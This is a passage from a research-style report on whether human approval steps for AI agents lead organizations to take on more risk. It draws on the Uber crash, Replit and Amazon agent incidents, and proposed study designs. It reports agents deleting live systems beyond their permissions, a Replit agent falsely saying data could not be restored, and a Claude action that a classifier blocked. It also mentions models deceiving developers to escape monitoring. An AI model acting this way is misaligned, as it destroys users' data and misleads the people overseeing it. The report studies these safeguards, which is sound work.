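Supervision of the operators was weak too. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the video unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

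The operator's presence best explains the braking design. Uber delayed hard braking because it worried about false alarms, and it could accept the delay because someone in the car was supposed to brake instead. The NTSB describes the operator as the main protection in an emergency. Without an operator, the same design would have been very hard to defend.

The explanation is less convincing for Volvo's brakes. Both companies said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the car could not resolve conflicting brake commands. These were real problems, but after the crash Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which command should take priority. Having an operator may have made a solution seem less urgent, although the NTSB doesn't report that anyone at Uber reasoned this way.

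Uber's removal of the second operator from its test cars is a poor example of risk compensation. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more cars and that the tablet had made recording events easy enough for one person. Running more cars was therefore a reason to halve the human safeguard, whereas risk compensation predicts that having a safeguard leads a company to run more cars. Uber might still have been more willing to remove one operator because the other remained.

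The NTSB blamed Uber's poor safety culture for the lack of supervision. The company's self-driving division had no safety department and had put its head of operations in charge of safety. A company like that might neglect several protections at once without using any of them as a reason to relax the others. The operator's inattention is easier to connect with a feeling of safety. She seems to have relied on the car, even though its designers were depending on her. The NTSB attributed her inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

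State rules also required less of Uber because a person was in the car. Seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing empty cars to submit a written statement that they met certain conditions, including that the cars could stop safely if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car didn't have to, and Uber submitted nothing. The order came too late to explain Uber's earlier decisions, and the state had no process for checking the statements.

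When Uber resumed testing self-driving cars in December 2018 after a fatal crash, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on and monitored the driver's attention in real time. It also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and kept to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The crash evidently led Uber to strengthen its safeguards and reduce its exposure at the same time, so stronger safeguards do not always encourage more risk.

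### Incidents at Replit and Amazon

Published accounts of agent incidents are much thinner than the NTSB's report, and the companies involved dispute some of them. Three are clear enough to compare:

| Incident | Agent's access | Approval required | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | Written instructions to ask first | Separate databases, better recovery, planning-only mode |
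| Amazon's cloud business, December 2025 | An engineer's permissions, which were too broad | Tool asks by default, but no second person had to agree | Compulsory peer review for access to live systems |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 | Gave advice that an engineer followed | Not reported | Extra checks reported, but Amazon denies new approval rules |

Replit sells a tool that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who founded the business-software community SaaStr, was trying it out when its agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

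Lemkin had asked for approval, but apparently nothing in the software enforced his request. He explained that he had not realized the test and live versions of his app shared a database, so even if the freeze made him feel safer, it did not lead him to knowingly give the agent more access. Replit's main response was to limit access by giving developers a separate test database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this change as a way of making experiments safer.

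The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report on the December incident, in which engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild the system it was working on. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon staff reportedly treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so it had the same permissions and could act without the approval from a second person that such changes normally needed.

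Amazon blames misconfigured permissions and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region. Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for permission by default. It is unclear from the published accounts whether that setting was on. If it was, the engineer may have approved the deletion. If someone had turned it off, the incident is no evidence about how well people review requests.

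The March case is even less clear. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, it says, the tool gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page, and the engineer, who stood between the tool and the live system, acted on it.

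Accounts also differ on what changed afterwards. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues, which Amazon denies. According to internal documents that Roytburg describes, an Amazon executive wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. The executive also acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and Roytburg notes that Amazon had been pushing engineers to adopt the tools. This suggests that Amazon expanded its use of AI before its safeguards were ready.

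None of these accounts shows an organization giving an agent more access because a person would approve its actions. Replit and Amazon's cloud business each strengthened their safeguards after an incident.

### Why counting incidents is not enough

Reports of this kind leave out how much work agents did without causing harm. Suppose the number of serious incidents rises from 10 to 20 in a year, while the number of actions agents take rises from one million to four million. Total harm has doubled even though the rate has fallen from 10 incidents per million actions to 5.

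Even with a count of total use, researchers would need to know how many incidents would have happened without approval. For example, if 20 incidents happened with approval in place, approval could have either reduced or increased harm. If organizations would otherwise have run 3 million actions at 8 incidents per million, there would have been 24 incidents, and approval prevented 4. If they would have run only 1 million actions at that rate, there would have been 8 incidents, and approval added 12.

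The Uber case comes closer to providing a count of use. The NTSB reports that test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and that the fleet's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. But there was no similar fleet without operators, or with Volvo's automatic braking left on, to compare it with, and one death is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

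Public reports are also a biased sample of incidents. An outage attracts more attention if an AI agent may have caused it, while a company can keep a small failure private. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools than without them, according to The Decoder. Outsiders can't check this claim about rates without figures on how often Amazon's engineers work with and without AI tools.

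Counting the incidents a safeguard prevented doesn't show whether total harm has risen or fallen. Anthropic describes how auto mode's classifier stopped Claude from shutting down programs across a large computing cluster and deleting training jobs using hundreds of AI chips. The block prevented a serious loss if Anthropic's staff would have given Claude the same access without the classifier, but if they gave it that access only because they trusted the classifier, the block just removed a danger the classifier had helped create.

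Incidents also lead companies to add approval steps, which can make the steps look harmful. A survey might find more past incidents at companies that require approval because they added the requirement in response to those incidents. Comparing one company before and after the change can make approval look more effective than it is. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the following months would probably be better even if reviewers approved everything.

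## Studies and data that would settle the question

To find out whether wider or riskier use of agents cancels out the benefit of an approval step, researchers need to compare the total harm agents do in similar organizations with and without one. No single study is likely to do this. An experiment can show whether managers take more risk when they feel protected, and a company can learn a lot by introducing approval to some teams before others. But serious accidents are so rare that only records from many companies could show whether total harm has changed.

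### What to measure

Any study needs five measures:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Permissions granted | Systems the agent can read or change, and what it can do there without asking |
| Actions per reviewer-hour | Agent actions divided by the hours people spend reviewing them |
| Time per approval | Seconds between a prompt appearing and the answer |
| Catch rate | Share of planted dangerous requests that reviewers refuse |
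| Total harm | All losses over the period, including those of customers and other outsiders |

Researchers could weight each permission by the largest loss it makes possible rather than simply count permissions, because one rule that allows any Python command gives an agent more power than twenty rules that each allow a single test. They should also include only the permissions in effect. Anthropic explains that the broad rules auto mode suspends stay in the settings file, so counting every rule in the file would include some that are inactive.

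The number of agent actions per reviewer-hour shows whether reviewing has kept up with volume. Even a conscientious reviewer who has to answer 200 requests an hour has only 18 seconds for each on average.

To measure the catch rate, researchers can plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did in its tester experiment. They should also record how often people refuse harmless requests, since someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Planted requests must be rare and equally common in every group, because people who expect a test pay more attention. Maheshri and Winston make a similar criticism of studies that put cameras in volunteers' cars, because drivers may behave differently when watched and the most reckless are unlikely to volunteer.

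Researchers need to weight incidents by severity. Suppose one group of companies has 100 incidents that cost $100 each and one that costs $50,000, while another has 50 that cost $100 each and two that cost $50,000 each. The second group has about half as many incidents, but its losses are 75% higher ($105,000 against $60,000). Researchers who score severity from 0 to 10 would have to convert the scores to losses, since a 7 may be thousands of times as costly as a 1. They also need to measure total losses, not only losses per action.

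### An experiment with managers

Researchers could recruit managers who decide on AI tools at work and have each of them run a simulated company. The manager chooses which of ten systems to connect an agent to, how many tasks to give it each week and how much to spend on other checks, such as backups. Before choosing, the manager learns one of three things, at random:

- There is no approval step.
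- There is an approval step, and it is probably weak.
- There is an approval step, and it is probably strong.

A weak approval step stops 15% of harmful actions and a strong one stops 80%. Researchers tell each manager which step they probably have, where "probably" means a 90% chance, and assign the steps at those odds. A few managers therefore expect a strong step but get a weak one, or the reverse, which lets researchers separate what managers believe from the protection they have without lying to anyone. Managers have seen no results in the first round, so any difference between the groups' choices must come from what they were told. In later rounds they see their losses, and researchers can check whether those who were wrong about their protection correct the mistake.

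Suppose the managers without approval choose 100 units of exposure on average, those who expect a weak step choose 110 and those who expect a strong one choose 180:

| Belief | Actual step | Exposure | Harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No step | None | 100 | 100 | n/a |
| Weak | Weak | 110 | 93.5 | 57% |
| Strong | Strong | 180 | 36 | 20% |
| Strong | Weak | 180 | 153 | 453% |

In this example, managers take on far more exposure when they expect a strong approval step. Harm still falls by nearly two-thirds if they are right, but it rises by half if they are wrong. If managers chose 180 units whether they expected a weak step or a strong one, that would suggest they respond to the mere presence of a human check.

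The experimenters should tell participants that another department answers the prompts without delaying the agent, so that the friction effect doesn't hide any risk compensation. They could tell another group about an automated check with the same catch rate, to test whether people respond to human approval specifically or to any kind of protection.

About 175 managers per group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in exposure. Maheshri and Winston argue that controlled driving tests remove the physical and financial risks that make people trade safety for speed. The managers therefore need something to lose, so their pay should rise with the work their agents complete and fall with the harm those agents cause. Even then, the experiment would test individuals playing alone for a few hundred dollars, not companies with lawyers, security teams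 and budgets.

A field version could use real decisions. Researchers would plant dangerous requests to measure how many each company's own reviewers catch, then tell a random half of the companies their results at once and the other half two months later. If managers withdraw agents' access after learning that their reviewers stop only 14% of dangerous commands, they had probably been relying on those reviewers. The delay would have to be short, and researchers should tell a company straight away about any immediate danger they find.

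### Claude Code's change of default

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and Team plans on 14 August 2026, but Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. Researchers with access to the data could use this difference as a natural experiment.

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose Team customers connected Claude Code to an average of 10 systems before the switch and 13 after it, while Enterprise customers went from 12 to 13. The estimated effect is the Team increase of three minus the Enterprise increase of one, or two systems. Subtracting the Enterprise increase removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a better model.

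The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the switch. Researchers can look for parallel trends in the months before August, and can repeat the analysis with a false date, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues did at Microsoft. Neither check would deal with causes that arrived together with the switch, and there were several:

- Price: on 7 August, Anthropic stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on the plans that were about to switch, but not on Enterprise plans. It says the number of tokens is small, so the effect may be small too.
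- Usage limits: MindStudio, a software company, reports that weekly limits fell by about 17% on 14 September, when a permanent 25% increase replaced a temporary 50% one. If Enterprise customers escaped the cut, it could hide a rise in use on the other plans.
- Choice: users who had already pinned a default kept it, and Enterprise administrators could turn auto mode on for everyone.
- Customers: Enterprise organizations tend to be larger, and their administrators may take months to approve new access.

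Because customers choose their own mode, researchers should compare all Team customers with all Enterprise customers, whichever mode they used. If the new default raised the share of customers in auto mode by 50 percentage points more on the Team plan than on the Enterprise plan, an average effect of two systems per Team customer would imply an effect of four systems per customer who switched because of the default. This calculation is valid only if the default had no effect on customers who stayed in the same mode.

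The comparison also ended quickly, because Anthropic extended the default to every plan in version 2.1.283. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) dates that version to late September, so the comparison lasted about six weeks, with one month of that before the usage limits changed. A developer can start giving an agent longer tasks in that time, but a company might need longer to decide whether to connect an agent to its payroll.

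Two smaller groups still start in Manual mode and could extend the comparison: organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law, and people on old versions of Claude Code. Neither group is typical, since the organizations handle medical records and the people on old versions may be slow to adopt anything new.

This study would test replacing human approval with a classifier, not introducing human approval. A rise in access on Team plans might mean that users trusted the classifier more than themselves, or only that the approval prompts had been holding them back. A fall would be more informative, because it would suggest that people had been willing to grant more access when they could approve each action.

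### A staggered introduction in one company

A company could directly test the effect of adding an approval step if some of its agents already act without asking. Suppose 40 of its teams use such agents. After six weeks of measurement, the company picks eight teams at random and requires a person to approve their agents' riskier actions. It adds eight more teams every six weeks until all 40 have the approval step, and stops measuring after 36 weeks. For 24 of those weeks, some teams have the step while others are still waiting, so researchers can compare them in the same week, with the same models and under the same budget pressure. Automatic blocks on the most dangerous actions should stay on throughout.

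Road safety researchers have used staggered dates in the same way to study US seat belt laws. Maheshri and Winston also cite a 2025 study of driver-assistance features that arrived at different times in different versions of otherwise identical cars. The company can improve on both designs by choosing the order at random.

Researchers should compare teams that have started using approval safeguards with teams still waiting to start. If the first eight teams kept widening their agents' access for months, using them as the baseline for later teams would make a real increase in the later teams' access look like no change.

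Scrutiny is harder to compare, because the waiting teams have no prompts to answer. Researchers could plant decoys in both groups, such as an agent about to delete what looks like a real database but is a worthless copy, and record whether anyone stops it in time. Suppose that without an approval step, people stop 10% of decoys by watching the agent. With one, they stop 14% at the prompt, but they watch less and stop only 4% in other ways. If the two kinds of checking are independent, the combined catch rate is 17.4%, compared with 22.6% if people had kept watching as closely as before. The reduced watching would therefore remove about 41% of the expected improvement, even with no change in access or volume.

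The calculation also needs data on access and volume, which determine exposure. Suppose exposure reaches 120 units in teams still waiting for the approval step and 150 in teams that have it, and the step stops 30% of harm. If each unit of exposure would otherwise cause one unit of harm, harm is 120 units without the step and 105 with it. The designers expected harm to fall to 84, so the added exposure offsets 58% of the expected reduction.

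The company would have to guard against some practical problems:

- Anticipation: a manager who knows that approval is coming in March may save up requests for access until then, which would exaggerate the effect. The company should not announce the dates in advance.
- Spillover: a reviewer who works for two teams may carry habits from one to the other, so teams that share reviewers should start together.
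- Product changes: Anthropic lists changes to Claude Code on seven separate days between 30 October and 10 November 2026. They altered which commands need permission and introduced a new default version of its Fable model. Every team should therefore update on the same day.

The study could still miss decisions that managers make for the whole company. If the board approves a large expansion of agents because a written approval policy exists, the expansion reaches every team at once, including those still waiting. Detecting this effect would require applying the same design across many companies, or across subsidiaries that control their own budgets.

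### How large the studies must be

Suppose reviewers normally refuse 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, and researchers want to know whether people who have been told about a second safeguard refuse only 12%. For two equal groups in which each person sees one planted command, the number needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

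Here p₁ is 0.17 and p₂ is 0.12. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The study would need about 775 people per group, or 1,550 in all, so Anthropic's 1,053 testers would be too few.

With exposure unchanged, a fall of this size removes 29% of the safeguard's benefit. A company that tested 50 reviewers could easily miss it. The company would expect them to refuse eight or nine dangerous commands at the higher rate and six at the lower one, and chance often produces a gap that large.

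Showing each person several planted commands reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because a reviewer who is careless with one command tends to be careless with the others. If each person saw five commands and each person's answers were moderately correlated (0.2), the study would need about 280 people per group instead of 775. The additional commands would also give each person more chances to realize they were being tested.

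Studies of serious accidents need far larger samples. Suppose 1% of companies have a severe agent accident each year and an approval step halves that rate. A one-year study would need about 4,700 companies with the step and 4,700 without it to detect the difference reliably. A single company can learn almost nothing from its own record, because even if 50 teams go a year without a severe accident, the true rate could still be as high as 6% per team per year.

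Researchers can pool records from many companies, but only if the companies define severe harm the same way and report how much their agents were used. Researchers can also count near-misses, such as a deletion that someone reversed from a backup or a leak that a network block stopped. Near-misses are more common than severe harms, so differences show up sooner.

Near-misses have to mean the same thing in the groups with and without an approval step. An approval step leaves a record of each refused request, but without one the same action just runs, perhaps harmlessly, and may not be counted as a near-miss. Graders who don't know which group a session came from should therefore assess every action the agents proposed. Near-misses can also become a poor guide to accidents if the safeguard changes how the two are related, as NASCAR's head-and-neck restraint did.

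### What each result would mean

Suppose agents would cause 100 units of harm without an approval step, and a short trial with attentive reviewers shows that the step stops 40%. The designers would then expect 60 units. The verdict depends on the harm that occurs once everyone has had time to adjust:

| Harm with the step | Offset | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Below 0% | Better than expected, probably because delays reduced agent use |
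| 60 | 0% | No offset |
| Between 60 and 100 (for example, 80) | Between 0% and 100% (50%) | Partial offset |
| 100 | 100% | Full offset |
| Above 100 (for example, 120) | Above 100% (150%) | Backfire |

A study should report a range with its estimate. If the best estimate is 80 units but anything from 55 to 105 is plausible, the result is compatible with every row of the table. A study that finds no statistically significant offset has not shown that there is none. To support "no offset", it would have to rule out any offset large enough to matter, and researchers should decide how large that is before they see the data.

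Introducing approval at random would measure the offset but not explain it. Finding the cause takes further evidence:

| Finding | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Access rises when managers believe the check is strong, and falls when they learn it is weak | Risk compensation |
| Access grows with the number of tasks completed without trouble, equally fast with and without approval | Earned trust |
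| Access jumps when a new model arrives, in both groups, and agents propose fewer harmful actions | Better models |
| Access grows after a budget cut or a higher output target, equally with and without approval | Cost pressure |

More than one explanation can be true at once. If agents' access grows with experience in both groups but faster in the group with an approval step, the step may be helping people trust the agent sooner. Researchers can test whether that trust is warranted by grading the agent's proposals and measuring how often they are harmful. If cost pressure raises access only where there is an approval step, managers may be using the step to justify cuts they already wanted to make.

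### Who holds the data

AI developers have the broadest records. Anthropic can compare permission modes, plans and versions across its customers. Without running a new experiment, it could publish harm rates for sessions with approval prompts turned off, alongside those it has released for manual approval and auto mode, and report the share of sessions its safety systems flag in each. These figures would still reflect differences between the users who chose each mode. Even when a developer can see that an agent deleted a table, it usually can't tell how valuable the table was. Because developers also sell the agents, outside researchers should be able to check their analysis.

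Companies that use agents know more about their losses, and many could collect the rest of the data. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide for administrators, describes how companies can send records of Claude Code's activity to their own systems. They have to turn this feature on, and the records omit the text of commands unless companies enable that separately. According to Anthropic, the record of a permission decision in Cowork, its agent for office work, contains the time, the tool, whether the answer was yes or no, and whether it came from a user or a standing rule. OpenAI's Codex keeps similar records, according to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). To calculate how long users spent reading a permission prompt, a company would also need to know when the prompt appeared.

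Few people seem to use such records. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 of 203 developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Current laws on reporting AI incidents would add little. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems, and the main high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Neither article requires anyone to report how much work agents did without incident.

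The Act's record-keeping rules may eventually be more useful. Companies that provide or use high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which could help researchers study agents that screen job applicants. But the Act doesn't require the logs to record how long a reviewer spent on each decision.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has an even higher reporting threshold. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage), and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A deleted company database would almost never qualify. The reports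 are exempt from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

Researchers and governments have called for more openness. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, ask for more transparency and reporting where research needs it. Their priorities for agents in the economy include sandboxes, realistic benchmarks, real-time monitoring and ways to trace an agent's actions, but not how safeguards change what organizations deploy.

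Incident forms would help more if they also recorded whether the action needed approval, whether someone approved it, what access the agent had gained since the approval step began, and how many actions the agent takes in a normal month. Companies without incidents would have to report the last two items as well, perhaps in an annual survey, because researchers would otherwise have nothing to compare the incidents with.
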